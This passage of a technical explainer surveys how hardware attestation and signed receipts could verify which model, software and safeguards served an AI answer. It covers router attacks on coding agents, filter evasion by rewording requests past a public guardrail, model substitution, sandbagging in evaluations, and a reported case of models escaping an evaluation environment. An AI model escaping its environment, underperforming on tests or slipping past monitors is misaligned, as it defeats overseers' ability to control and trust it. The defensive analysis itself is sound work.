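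In May 2026, *Is private inference real yet?*, a public dashboard that tests providers daily, recorded a similar administration route in models that Phala served through RedPill, another gateway. The measured start-up script included an instruction to install the operator's key, so outsiders could use attestation to find the flaw. The dashboard rated Tinfoil more favourably after a manual audit, although its automated probes failed to verify any of the Tinfoil models they tried.

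The dashboard also describes a substitution at NEAR AI. On 5 May a client asked for DeepSeek-V3.1 and received evidence for Qwen3.5-122B. The client detected the substitution immediately by comparing the two names, whereas the tests of shadow APIs needed many answers to detect one. The comparison works only if the attested software reports the right name. With a weight hash, the client would not have to rely on the reported name.

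### AEGIS, a router for providers that attest nothing

Customers who use GPT or Claude through a router can get evidence about the router but not the model. AEGIS, the gateway from Xie and colleagues' June 2026 paper, protects them against a malicious router operator. Such an operator could alter a command before a coding agent runs it, replace a software package with a malicious lookalike, attack only when a certain word appears, or search the traffic for passwords.

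In AEGIS, Xie and colleagues put only the code that handles the text inside an Amazon TEE. Customer accounts, billing and the choice of provider account stay on the ordinary host. The TEE forwards each request unchanged, and only to addresses in its measured image. In the prototype, the host could choose among three approved destinations but couldn't add another. All four attacks succeeded against an ordinary router and failed against AEGIS.

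The team measured the delay with a local stand-in for the model provider. A small request took 5.7 milliseconds longer, and the relay program would have added 3.7 of those even without a TEE. A request of 4 MB took 183 milliseconds longer, because the machine has to encrypt and copy every byte. Opening an attested session added a one-time delay of 12 milliseconds. Typical calls to three real providers took between 0.9 and 1.2 seconds, so the delay hardly matters for ordinary prompts.

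AEGIS checks the router before releasing any text, whereas a client that relies on receipts alone can check one only after sending the prompt. Receipts can also come too late for a coding agent. Phala's receipt covers the complete answer, so the agent may run a command from the first part before the receipt arrives. Both designs still expose message sizes and timing, and Xie and colleagues cite work that reconstructs text from such patterns.

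The paper assumes that the model provider is honest. A reseller that used AEGIS couldn't send GPT-5 requests to GLM-4-9B, because the TEE forwards the request, including the model's name, to an approved address. OpenAI could still answer with another model, and AEGIS would deliver that answer unchanged. AEGIS is usable today because it doesn't need the provider's cooperation, but for the same reason it gives no evidence about the provider's software, weights or safeguards.

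### Why open weights and dedicated servers make attestation easier

| Layer | Cohere | Tinfoil | Phala |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | The proxy or Intel checks the CPU, and NVIDIA the GPU | The client checks the CPU, which has checked the GPU at start-up | The gateway checks the provider and reports the patch level |
| Serving software | Measurements must match a signed release | Measurements must match a public log | Evidence for the gateway, and varying evidence for the providers |
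| Model identity | Measurements change with the model | Public hash of the weights | Usually unknown |

None of the three returns separate evidence about the remaining layers (safeguards, test record and organisational controls). A customer who wants to know whether the measured software includes a filter has to look for it in the code.

An earlier version of Phala's gateway also relayed requests to providers without attestation, but customers could require an attested provider. Phala's *Attested Routing* shows that, with this requirement, a request for the open-weight model GLM-5.2 could succeed, while a request for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 always failed because no attested provider offered it. Any company with suitable GPUs can download an open-weight model and serve it with attestation, but it would need Anthropic's consent to serve Claude.

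Open weights also make the evidence easier to interpret. A customer can recompute the hash from public files and look up what other people have found about those same files. If an attacker breaks the TEE, customers' prompts are at risk, but the weights are already public. A provider with secret weights also has to protect them from whoever runs the machines.

A dedicated server makes the task easier in other ways. Cohere can ask a business customer to install a proxy, and the customer has to accept only the few configurations used on the servers dedicated to it. No shared router has to read its requests. In a shared service, every customer's verifier has to keep up with every update to the fleet. The main interfaces of OpenAI and Anthropic use a shared fleet and secret weights, so they lack the advantages of both dedicated servers and public weights.

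## Proving that a safeguard ran or that a model passed a test

Safeguards and test results are the layers that matter most for preventing misuse, but none of the services from Apple, Google, Cohere, Tinfoil or Phala gives clients separate evidence about either. Researchers have built prototypes that let a server prove that it ran a particular filter, or that a particular set of weights got a particular score on a test. These proofs don't show that the filter catches what it should or that the test included the right questions.

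### A public wrapper around a private agent

A company can advertise a safety filter for its AI agent and leave it switched off. Most companies treat their system prompts and agent designs as trade secrets, so they are unwilling to publish the whole agent to show that the filter is on. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits the program into a public wrapper, which contains the filter (or "guardrail"), and a private agent.

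1. The wrapper starts in a TEE, which measures it. Anyone can compute the expected measurement from the wrapper's source code.
2. The developer loads the agent. The measurement doesn't cover the agent, so its design stays private.
3. The wrapper acts as the agent's only route to a language model, and applies the filter to the agent's inputs, tool calls and outputs.
4. The wrapper computes d = H(x, r), the hash of the user's input x and the response r. The TEE signs d together with the wrapper's measurement.
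5. The user checks the signature, compares the measurement with the expected one, and recomputes d from the text of the conversation.

If a developer disables the filter, the measurement changes, and if they edit the answer afterwards, d no longer matches. The team changed a line of the filter's code 10 times, the answer 100 times, and a random byte of the signed document 100 times, and the checks caught every change. This suggests the team implemented the checks correctly, but any correct use of hashes and signatures should pass these tests.

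The agent is a harder problem, because it runs beside the filter and the TEE doesn't measure it. An agent that could execute commands inside the TEE might bypass the filter after the measurement. Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers load only prompts and other text that can't run as code. This works only if the measured software has no flaw that the text could exploit.

The evidence also covers only what runs inside the TEE. The team used OpenClaw, an open-source agent, with GPT-5.1 as its model and Llama Guard 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, as the filter. The wrapper called both models through outside APIs. A valid proof therefore shows that the wrapper sent the text to a service offering Llama Guard 3, but not which weights the service ran. As the tests of shadow APIs showed, the model name an API lists is weak evidence of which model it serves. A developer could close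 this gap by also running the filter model in a TEE and using a hash tree to verify its weights, as Tinfoil does.

In a demonstration on the messaging app Telegram, a user asks whether to put $20,000 of savings into a newly launched crypto token. The agent advises against it and offers a signed document. This version leaves the question out of the signed data, so the user can verify that the wrapper produced the advice, but not that the advice was a response to the question.

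### What the proof costs and what the filter misses

Jin and colleagues ran the agent and its filters both on AWS Nitro Enclaves (Amazon's TEEs) and on an ordinary server. The second filter, Loki, picks out factual claims in an answer and checks them by searching the web.

| Task | Ordinary server | TEE | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 checks a message | 421 ms | 547 ms | 30% |
| The agent answers a message from the same set | 2,050 ms | 2,828 ms | 38% |
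| Loki checks an answer | 15,964 ms | 20,408 ms | 28% |
| The agent answers a factual question | 1,930 ms | 2,408 ms | 25% |

The extra time comes from encryption and from the network proxies inside the TEE. Producing each signed document adds about 100 ms, and the user can check it in 5 ms. People chatting with an agent would probably accept these delays.

The server costs 18.5 times as much, at $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104. A Nitro Enclave has to hold everything the filter needs in memory, including a Linux kernel, so the developer has to rent a much larger machine. The difference is about $130 a month, which is a lot for a hobbyist but little for a company.

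The filter's accuracy is a more serious limitation. On ToxicChat, a set of real messages to a chatbot, Llama Guard 3 had a precision of 0.59 and a recall of 0.54 for unsafe content. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × 0.59 × 0.54 / (0.59 + 0.54) = 0.56.

For every 100 unsafe messages, the filter would catch 54 and miss 46, and it would also wrongly flag about 38 harmless messages. Any answers to the 46 missed messages would come with valid proof that the filter had run. Loki did better, catching 81 of 100 false answers.

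For this reason, Jin and colleagues warn against advertising proof of execution as proof of safety. A user who sees a valid signature may trust an agent more than its filter justifies, and would then be worse off than with no proof.

Proof that a safeguard ran is stronger evidence that it worked when a program can apply the safeguard's rules exactly. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) describes a system that turns each user's prompt into a list of the tools and system calls the agent may use. A monitor inside a TEE checks every action against the list, blocks any that aren't on it, and records its decisions as evidence that several regulators can check independently. On an Intel TDX machine with an NVIDIA H100, the attestations added less than 1% to the running time.

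If the list doesn't include sending email, the monitor can block an email without interpreting it. But KNOX also uses a language model to judge whether actions comply with privacy laws. The record of that check proves what the language model decided, but the model can be wrong in the same way as Llama Guard 3.

### A secret test on secret weights

Proving that a model passed a test is difficult when both the model and the test are secret. An auditor who sends test questions through a provider's API reveals them to the provider, which may train its next model on them. A provider that hands over its weights risks losing its most valuable asset. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes that both sides send their secrets to a TEE instead.

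1. The TEE starts from a public image, creates a key pair and signs evidence that includes the public key.
2. The provider and the auditor each check the evidence. The provider then uses the public key to send its weights in encrypted form, and the auditor sends the audit program and the questions in the same way.
3. The TEE decrypts everything and runs the audit in a sandbox, so that neither side's code can interfere with the measurements.
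4. The audit program returns a single overall score. The TEE signs a statement that ties the score to the hash of the weights and the hash of the audit, publishes it in a transparency log and shuts down.
5. When a TEE later serves the model to users, it hashes the weights again and stops if they don't match the log. Each answer comes with a signed statement that covers the weights' hash, the prompt, the answer and the score.

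For the clinic, the log might record that weights d902 scored 97% on audit 41c8 (the numbers are invented), and every answer would refer to d902. The clinic could then rely on the score without seeing the weights or the questions. It would still have to trust whoever approved the audit, because the hash of a secret test doesn't reveal how hard the test is. In this design, the auditor and a regulator agree on the questions and the program beforehand.

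Schnabl and colleagues also built their prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, which can't use GPUs. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and rounded its weights to 4 bits to save memory. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), XSum (news articles to summarise) and ToxicChat. They ran the same prompts on ordinary servers and on a GPU.

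| | TEE, 4 cores | Ordinary server, 4 cores | Ordinary server, 8 cores | GPU, 16-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The paper puts the TEE's cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but this figure matches the ratio for the ordinary four-core server ($2.61 against $0.12). At the listed prices, the TEE costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. Most of that difference comes from not using a GPU, since the TEE only doubles the cost of the ordinary server.

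The score may not apply to the model that clients use, because the provider can have a rounded version audited and serve the full one. In an optional first step, a TEE rounds the weights and signs a statement that the rounded file came from the full one. The argument for this is that the rounded model is a good approximation, but the results give it mixed support. The rounded model did clearly worse on MMLU, although it also had a shorter context. The rates of toxic answers correspond to 12 and 13 answers out of 500, too few to show a difference either way. A client who cares about refusals should prefer an audit of the weights that will answer its requests.

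### Google's trial with Gemini

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 27 August 2026) announced that Google had let outsiders test a proprietary Gemini model in this way. AVERI, an institute for AI verification, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unreleased prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own secret prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. The model ran on an NVIDIA H100 in Google's cloud.

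The nonprofit OpenMined supplied PySyft, the software that coordinated the exchange. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators couldn't see the weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the responses. A 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute had used only GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset. NIST is also working with OpenMined and plans to use what it learns in voluntary standards.

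Google wanted to protect its inference code as well as its weights, but evaluators who can't read that code can't rule out that it copies their prompts to Google. The technical report *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting each side black out parts of its code, provided a tool confirms that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list. The list includes functions for arithmetic but not functions that send data over a network. The evaluators can then be fairly confident that the hidden code doesn't leak their prompts, even though they don't know what it computes.

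Trask and colleagues assume that the cloud provider and the chip maker won't collude. In this trial, Google both provided the cloud and owned the model, so the evaluators' secrecy depended on the chip makers and on how well their hardware withstands attacks by a company that keeps it in its own data centre. Using another company's cloud would have separated the two roles, but Google would have had to send its model's weights there.

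The report gives the extra computing cost as under 5%, a figure it takes from a 2023 article on the H100.

The trial protected the evaluators' questions. But Ansari found in May that Google's Vertex AI interface doesn't offer inference inside a TEE, so clients can't check that the Flash Lite answering their requests has the weights the evaluators tested. *Attestable Audits* includes that check in its last step.

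A provider could also test many models and publicise only the best result. Trask and colleagues cite research that found one leading laboratory had tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, and then published the top scorer. Signed scores would not prevent this unless the log also contained the failed attempts.

### Other properties, and whether GPUs have changed the costs

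Attestation can cover many other facts about how a provider made and tested a model. In *Laminator*, Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024) set out to make model cards (the fact sheets that developers publish with their models) verifiable. Their system ran small classifiers on Intel's SGX. *PAL\*M* (2026) extended the approach to language models on a TDX machine with an H100.

| Property | What the signed statement ties together | System |
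|---|---|---|
| Make-up of the training data | Dataset and a statistic, such as the share of women in it | Both |
| Training | Dataset, settings and resulting weights | Both |
| Fine-tuning or rounding | Old weights, method and new weights | PAL\*M |
| Accuracy | Weights, test set and score | Both |
| Fairness and robustness | Weights, test set and score | Laminator |
| One answer | Input, weights and output | Both |
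| Chat session | Earlier conversation, input, weights and output | PAL\*M |

A verifier can combine statements that contain the same hash. For example, one statement might establish that a provider fine-tuned the weights with hash d902 on a certain dataset, another that those weights got a certain score, and a third that they produced a certain answer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) suggests that regulators could use such evidence to confirm that a developer ran a required safety evaluation or kept a prohibited dataset out of training.

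These statements have the same limit as the proof that a filter ran. *Laminator* states that attestation "guarantees the computations done, not their correctness". For example, it can show that a developer trained a model with a method for protecting personal data, but not that the developer programmed the method correctly.

Training data presents a practical difficulty, because large datasets don't fit in protected memory. The training program reads records from an untrusted disk in random order. If the TEE hashed the dataset only at the start, the operator could change records afterwards. If it hashed the records in the order it read them, the result would be different every time. PAL\*M instead multiplies the records' hashes together:

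M = h(b₁) · h(b₂) · … · h(bₙ) (mod q),

where b₁ to bₙ are the records and q is a very large prime. Take three records with hashes 5, 7 and 12, and let q be 101. Their product is 420, which leaves a remainder of 16 in whatever order the program reads them. If the operator replaces the last record with one whose hash is 13, the product is 455 and the remainder is 51. PAL\*M attaches each record's position number to it before hashing, so the operator can't swap two records unnoticed either.

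For Llama-3.1-8B, with the data held in memory, PAL\*M took the following times:

| Operation | Without measurement and attestation | With both | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 268.3 min | 268.8 min | 0.2% |
| Rounding the weights | 774 s | 813 s | 5% |
| MMLU, all 57 subjects | 7.73 min | 7.93 min | 3% |
| Session of 50 prompts | 227 s | 256 s | 13% |
| Single prompt | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 198% |

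The paper reports lower percentages, such as 66% for the single prompt, because it divides the extra time by the new total instead of the original time. Nearly all of the extra time for the single prompt is spent hashing 15 GB of weights. A service could avoid repeating this for every answer by hashing the weights once at start-up, as in *Trusted Model Environment*. Laminator similarly cut the extra time for its smallest classifier from 29.7 ms to 0.9 ms by having the TEE attest a signing key once and then using that key to sign each prediction.

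GPU support has made attested tests much faster. Schnabl and colleagues' TEE was about 110 times slower than their GPU, and it ran a rounded model. PAL\*M ran the same model without rounding, and attesting a full MMLU test added 12 seconds. Those 12 seconds exclude the slowdown from the TEE itself, because PAL\*M's baseline also ran inside one. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* gives that slowdown as under 7% for a model of this size. Together, the two would make an attested test take about a tenth longer than an ordinary one.

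These results are for small models. PAL\*M assumes that the weights fit in one GPU's memory, and Google's trial also used a single H100. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers protected GPUs better suited to such tasks than to work spread over many processors. Blackwell's encrypted links between GPUs should help, but none of these prototypes has tested them.

### Attackers can study a public safeguard

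Users of Jin and colleagues' system can check the wrapper only because its code is public, which also helps attackers. An attacker can run Llama Guard 3 on their own computer and reword a request until it passes, without needing an account that a provider could suspend. The attacker may also be the developer who presents the proof. Jin and colleagues describe a developer who has learned to get a financial news agent's misleading advice past the filter, while the agent still shows users a valid proof.

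One proposal is that users should insist on filters that researchers have tested thoroughly and regard as best practice. Most users can't judge a filter themselves, so they would rely on shared benchmarks and published attacks. This is how cryptographers came to trust the ciphers in common use. But a secret key still protects a published cipher, and a published filter has no equivalent. Large providers keep their production safeguards secret partly for this reason.

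A filter doesn't have to be public to be attested. A public wrapper could load secret filter weights and sign their hash. An auditor could test the same weights in a TEE, as Schnabl and colleagues do with a whole model, and publish the score. The client would then know that the auditor had tested the same filter that checked its request, while attackers would learn only a hash and a score. The client would have to trust the auditor instead of the research community.

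Some auditors already have the necessary access. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, reports in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that its specialists look for weaknesses in Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards. If they signed their findings together with a hash of the safeguard they tested, clients could link those findings to a running service.

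Secrecy also matters less for a weak filter. Attackers hardly need to study one that misses 46 of 100 unsafe messages.

### Attacks invented after the test

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a paper on auditing proprietary models, argues that attack exercises only test known threats. A signed result has the same limitation, and may cover even the known threats poorly. Only 1.78% of the ToxicChat prompts are attempted jailbreaks, or about nine in a sample of 500, so the toxicity score in *Attestable Audits* provides very little evidence about jailbreaks of any kind. Even for ordinary prompts, 12 toxic answers out of 500 are compatible with a true rate from about 1.4% to 4.1%.

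Keeping the test questions secret prevents a provider from training its model on them. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of 31 models. Secrecy doesn't help if the model can detect that it is being tested, and Schnabl and colleagues mention research on models that deliberately underperform in evaluations.

Attestation is more useful after someone discovers a new attack. Suppose weights d902 pass an audit in January, and a researcher publishes a new jailbreak in June. The auditor adds it to the test and reruns the audit, which may take only minutes for a small model on a GPU. If d902 fails, clients that consult the log can stop sending it requests. They can also use their stored records to identify which earlier answers came from the vulnerable weights.

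A client could therefore require a model to have passed the latest version of the audit, much as it requires a recent security patch. If the model still gives a dangerous answer, the user has a signed record linking that answer to the audited weights and their score. Schnabl and colleagues suggest giving such records to the regulator as evidence that the audit was inadequate.

Schnabl and colleagues bind the score only to the weights. The score applies to a service that also has a system prompt and filters only if the signed result includes the hashes of the prompt and filters, and the auditor repeats the test whenever the provider changes either.

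## Signed receipts and common formats: AEX, AIR and TRACE

OpenAI or Anthropic could send clients signed evidence about each answer by adding a field to the response. Most model interfaces exchange JSON, a text format made of named fields, and client programs normally ignore fields they don't recognise, so the addition wouldn't break customers' software. Phala already issues receipts, but in its own format. In 2026 several groups proposed formats that any provider could use.

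*AEX* (Guan, 2026) describes the simplest approach, which needs no special hardware. It extends existing interfaces so that a provider, or a gateway in front of it, signs a statement that a particular answer belongs to a particular request.

### Commitments to a request and a streamed answer

The client adds an `attestation` field to its request. It can include a nonce there and mark the attestation as required, in which case a service that can't sign must return an error instead of an unsigned answer. The response has a field of the same name, with a signature over two hashes that Guan calls commitments.

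To compute the request commitment, both sides write the request's fields in a standard order and spacing, add the nonce, and hash the result. The client still has its original request, so it can compare its own hash with the commitment. Without the nonce, anyone who saw the commitment to a short request could find the text by hashing likely candidates.

A commitment to the whole request would often fail because many gateways add harmless fields, such as a tracking number. The client can therefore exclude some fields or name the only ones that count. If it names the fields that count, the commitment also records which of them were absent. For example, if a client names `model`, `messages` and `tools` but sends no `tools` field, a reseller that quietly adds a tool changes the commitment, and the client detects the change.

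For a complete answer, the output commitment is a single hash. Most chat services stream their answers in small chunks, which calls for a chain of hashes:

chain₀ = H(r ‖ e)

chainᵢ = H(chainᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(i ‖ chunkᵢ)),

where r is the commitment to the client's request and e the commitment to the request as the service finally ran it. If nobody changed the request, e equals r. The provider signs the last value in the chain.

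This example uses the toy hash from Tinfoil's tree, which is the remainder after division by 97. The chunks are 41, 20 and 77, and chain₀ is 05. The first chunk gives 141 mod 97 = 44, so chain₁ is 0544 mod 97 = 59. The next two chain values are 09 and 16, and the provider signs 16.

| Chunks that arrive | Chain the client computes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 41, 20, 77 | 05, 59, 09, 16 | Matches the signed value |
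| 41, 77 | 05, 59, 66 | Mismatch: a chunk is missing |
| 41, 77, 20 | 05, 59, 66, 33 | Mismatch: two chunks have changed places |
| 41, 20 | 05, 59, 09 | No final signature: the answer broke off |

A missing chunk can change the meaning of an answer, for example by omitting "unless the patient takes warfarin". The provider can also sign intermediate values, called checkpoints, so that a client whose connection fails can verify how much of the answer it received is genuine.

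### Who changed the text on the way

Many companies put their own gateway between their staff and a model provider. The gateway may add instructions to the prompt, remove names from the answer or combine a streamed answer into a single response. In AEX, each intermediary that the client trusts can sign a receipt containing hashes of the request or answer before and after the change, and a label for the policy it applied. The receipts must form an unbroken chain from the client's request to the request the service ran, and from the provider's original answer to the answer the client received.

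The client usually doesn't have the intermediate text, so it can learn who changed the answer but not what they changed. If an intermediary rewrites a stream, AEX forbids checkpoints, because they would attest to parts of an answer that the client never received. One of these receipts could record a safety filter redacting a sentence, which would give the client a little evidence about safeguards.

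Guan starts from the shadow APIs, and AEX would work well against them. A reseller that sold GLM-4-9B as GPT-5 couldn't produce OpenAI's signature. One that passed the request to a cheaper OpenAI model would have to change the `model` field, and then the request commitment wouldn't match. A client could detect either substitution from a single answer, but it has to require OpenAI's signature, because otherwise the reseller could sign the answers itself.

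AEX is much weaker when the provider is the suspect. Guan lists what a valid signature doesn't prove:

- that the answer is true;
- that the provider used particular weights or hardware;
- that there were no hidden prompts, private document searches or policy systems;
- that the client can see every intermediate version of a rewritten answer;
- that a change by a trusted intermediary was correct, reasonable or no larger than necessary.

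*FlashProve-Next*'s objection to receipts signed by the party under suspicion therefore also applies to AEX. A signature would at least help a customer in a dispute, because OpenAI couldn't later deny having sent that answer to that request.

Cryptography is unlikely to be the bottleneck in AEX. In a prototype with a simulated provider on one computer, Guan's gateway took a median of 0.5 milliseconds to verify a simple answer and 1.5 milliseconds to verify a rewritten stream. These figures don't show how AEX would perform in a large service.

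### AIR, a receipt from inside a TEE

Guan suggests that a TEE could do the signing. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) specifies a receipt signed this way. The serving program creates a signing key inside the TEE, and the hardware's evidence covers the key. After each inference, the program signs a receipt, which is typically smaller than a kilobyte.

AIR is an individual submission to the IETF, which anyone can make, and not a standard. The IETF lists Tsyrulnikov's draft as "Work in Progress", dated 5 July 2026. It expires on 6 January 2027 unless the author renews it.

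The receipt has 16 required fields, and the draft sorts them by how far a client can check them.

| What the client can check the field against | Required fields |
|---|---|
| The hardware's attestation evidence | Hash of that evidence; measurements of the platform and software |
| Something the client already has | Hashes of the weights, the request and the response |
| Nothing beyond the signing program's word | Issuer, time, receipt number and format; model name and version; policy version; sequence number; running time; memory used; security mode |

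Eleven of the 16 are in the last row. The serving program copies even the measurements into the receipt, so they count as hardware evidence only after the client obtains the original evidence, verifies it and finds the same values there. The client must also reject receipts that lack the measurements it needs. On Intel's TDX, AIR makes the registers that identify the application optional, so a provider could omit them and still issue a valid receipt.

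The "security mode" field is self-reported, with the value "production" or "evaluation". Tsyrulnikov tells clients to reject "evaluation" if they need a production service, but not to trust "production", because a program designed to deceive them would report that too. For the same reason, the IETF's working group removed a similar field, a device's declaration of its own security level, from an earlier token format.

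The model hash identifies the files, not the computation, so a server can round the weights in memory and still report the same hash. Tinfoil avoids this problem by measuring the inference program's start-up options. Like any hash of weights, the model hash also relies on the program that computed it and doesn't show that the answers are safe or correct. The hashes of the request and response identify the two texts but don't prove that the model produced the response from the request.

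For large models, the biggest gap is GPU evidence. AIR's first version covers only CPU evidence, and Tsyrulnikov forbids providers from presenting a receipt as proof that a GPU was in its protected mode. The demonstration software performs the full check only on AWS Nitro Enclaves, which can't use GPUs. On Intel machines, the evidence for the signing key and the evidence from start-up are in separate documents, and this split evidence doesn't count under AIR as proof that the receipt came from a TEE.

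Receipts also become less useful as audit records over time. A nonce proves freshness only to the client that sent it. An auditor reading the receipt a year later has only the program's own timestamp, which on Nitro comes from the host machine's clock. The auditor also can't tell whether the provider withheld other receipts. A public log with independent timestamps could show that a receipt existed by a certain date, but not that every receipt was logged.

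Competing formats are another obstacle. *AI Attestation Receipts*, an IETF draft from August 2026, lists AIR alongside one format for AI agents' actions and another for access decisions between machines. It says the formats address adjacent or overlapping problems. A client that uses several providers may need a verifier for each format.

### TRACE and the policy an agent ran under

TRACE is a format for AI agents, whose tool calls can do more damage than the text they write. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced on 25 August that OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, had contributed TRACE to the foundation. OPAQUE developed the format with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute.

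AIR has only a text label for the policy in force. The sample record in *TRACE v0.1*, the format's documentation, goes further:

| Part of the record | Sample content |
|---|---|
| Model | Provider, name, version and hash of the weights |
| Runtime | AMD SEV-SNP and a measurement |
| Policy | Hash of the rules, version 1.2.0, mode "enforce" |
| Data | "Confidential" |
| Tools | Three calls, with a hash of their transcript |
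| Software build | Who built it, and a hash |
| Appraisal | "Affirming", with the verifier's address |

The record also links to an entry in a public log. A bank could use the record to check that a payments agent ran under the approved rules, and later compare the agent's transcript of tool calls with the signed hash. The verifier has already appraised the hardware evidence, so the bank does not need to examine it, as in RFC 9334's passport pattern.

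OPAQUE (2026) supports its case for such records with an incident at OpenAI. During a cybersecurity evaluation for which OpenAI had deliberately reduced some safeguards, models escaped their environment and compromised Hugging Face infrastructure. OPAQUE concludes that written policies and sandbox settings don't prove which controls stayed in force or what a system did. That is true, although OPAQUE has a commercial interest in saying so. The incident is a less convincing argument for TRACE in particular. OpenAI already knew that it had reduced the safeguards. TRACE's reference software also applies its policy where an agent calls a tool through a standard connection, so an agent that found another route might leave no entry in the transcript.

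The sample record also names Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model and gives a hash of its weights, which may be weaker evidence than it looks. If the agent calls Claude through Anthropic's interface, the weights never enter the AMD machine that the record attests, so the agent could only repeat a hash that Anthropic had supplied. The TRACE sample has no label to show clients whether the machine measured a value or someone else supplied it.

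In June, the documentation described TRACE as a developer preview that could still change in ways that break compatibility. The Linux Foundation counted nearly 135,000 downloads of TRACE in ten weeks, but downloads don't show how many services issue records.

### How often to attest again

A check at start-up does not cover later events. Suppose an attacker exploits a flaw in the clinic's running server, rather than restarting it with altered software, and starts a second program that sends prompts elsewhere. The serving image would still have the hash 7c3e, because the processor measured it before the attack.

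*A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by adding runtime checks to the usual checks of the platform and software image. A monitor inside the protected environment looks for changes to important parts of the operating system, unexpected programs and connections to unapproved addresses, then reports PASS, ALERT or FAIL. The paper is a public draft, dated May 2026, from two companies and MITRE, an American research nonprofit.

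The default interval between checks is 60 seconds. Suppose a server handles 50 requests a second. An attacker who attacks just after a check can reach about 3,000 requests before the next one, or about 4.3 million if checks are daily. An attacker might also stop the server from reporting, so the draft recommends treating silence as a failure after twice the interval, which is two minutes by default. A FAIL immediately cancels every unexpired assurance about that machine, and the machine can lose access to the keys it needs. The operator should then replace the machine instead of repairing it.

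Clients can also request an unscheduled check, for example after news of an attack. During a long session, a client could query the server's current status instead of relying on the check it made when it connected. The draft's connection requirements include this query as optional guidance, and providers decide how to implement it.

Frequent checks catch only what the monitor looks for. Spina and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss an attacker who behaves like the normal program or hides data in permitted traffic. Keeping the raw evidence inside the TEE protects privacy and saves bandwidth, but the client receives only the monitor's verdict. Because a badly configured monitor could sign PASS indefinitely, the draft recommends measuring the monitor's own configuration.

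The draft is more specific about safeguards than AIR or TRACE. It calls for hashing the system prompts, filter rules and safety policies when the server loads them, preferably from separate files so that a change to one doesn't alter the hash of the whole program. Weights can exceed 100 GB, so the draft avoids hashing them in full at every start. Instead, the owner encrypts the weight files so that decryption fails if anyone has altered them, and the server records the resulting digest as evidence.

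A provider with a large service would probably have to change its network as well. The client needs an encrypted connection that runs all the way to the TEE, but many load balancers and content delivery networks decrypt the traffic on the way. The client then receives the intermediary's key instead of the TEE's, and can't match it to the evidence. According to Spina and colleagues, this affects most real deployments. One remedy is a second layer of encryption that only the TEE can remove, which Apple and Cohere use to protect requests behind their load balancers.

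### A posture statement for one answer

None of the four formats covers all six layers of posture.

| Layer | AEX | AIR | TRACE | MITRE's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | None | CPU measurements | Measurement and appraisal | CPU and GPU evidence, with patch levels |
| Serving software | None | Measurements | Measurement and build record | Measurements and runtime checks |
| Model identity | Name only | Hash of the weights | Hash of the weights | Integrity check when decrypting |
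| Safeguards | Receipts for declared changes | Policy label | Hash of the policy and its mode | Hash of prompts, filter rules and policies |
| Test record | None | None | None | None |
| Organisational controls | None | None | None | Out of scope |

A provider could combine them and add the last two layers. The example statement below uses invented values and accompanies one answer from a hosted model. Its signature also covers the client's nonce and the hashes of the request and response.

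| Layer | Field | Source | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Genuine CPU and GPU, current patches, debugging off | Measured by hardware | 40 seconds |
| Serving software | Image 7c3e | Measured by hardware | 26 hours |
| Model identity | Weights d902, run at 16 bits | Reported by software | 26 hours |
| Safeguards | Filter rules f552; the filter passed this answer | Reported by software | 26 hours for the rules, under a second for the result |
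| Test record | Weights d902 with filter rules e310 scored 97% on audit 41c8 | Asserted by people | 40 days |
| Organisational controls | Two people must approve each release | Asserted by people | 5 months |

The hardware signed a new report 40 seconds ago, but the image hash in that report dates from when the server started, 26 hours ago. If the age column showed 40 seconds for both, a client might think the hardware had just remeasured the running program. The weights count as "reported by software" because the serving program hashed them. A client that has reason to trust image 7c3e can rely on that hash almost as much as on a hardware measurement. The test score counts as "asserted by people" because an auditor chose the questions.

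A hospital wants the model to summarise patients' letters. A hobbyist runs a text adventure game and has spent weeks tuning its prompts for weights d902. Their clients apply different rules to the same statement.

| Layer | Hospital's rule | Met? | Hobbyist's rule | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Hardware report less than two minutes old | Yes | None | |
| Serving software | An image that the hospital's auditor has examined | Yes | None | |
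| Model identity | Any weights that have passed audit 41c8 | Yes | Weights d902 | Yes |
| Safeguards | The same filter rules as in the audit | No | None | |
| Test record | At least 95%, less than 90 days old | Yes | None | |
| Organisational controls | Evidence less than a year old | Yes | None | |

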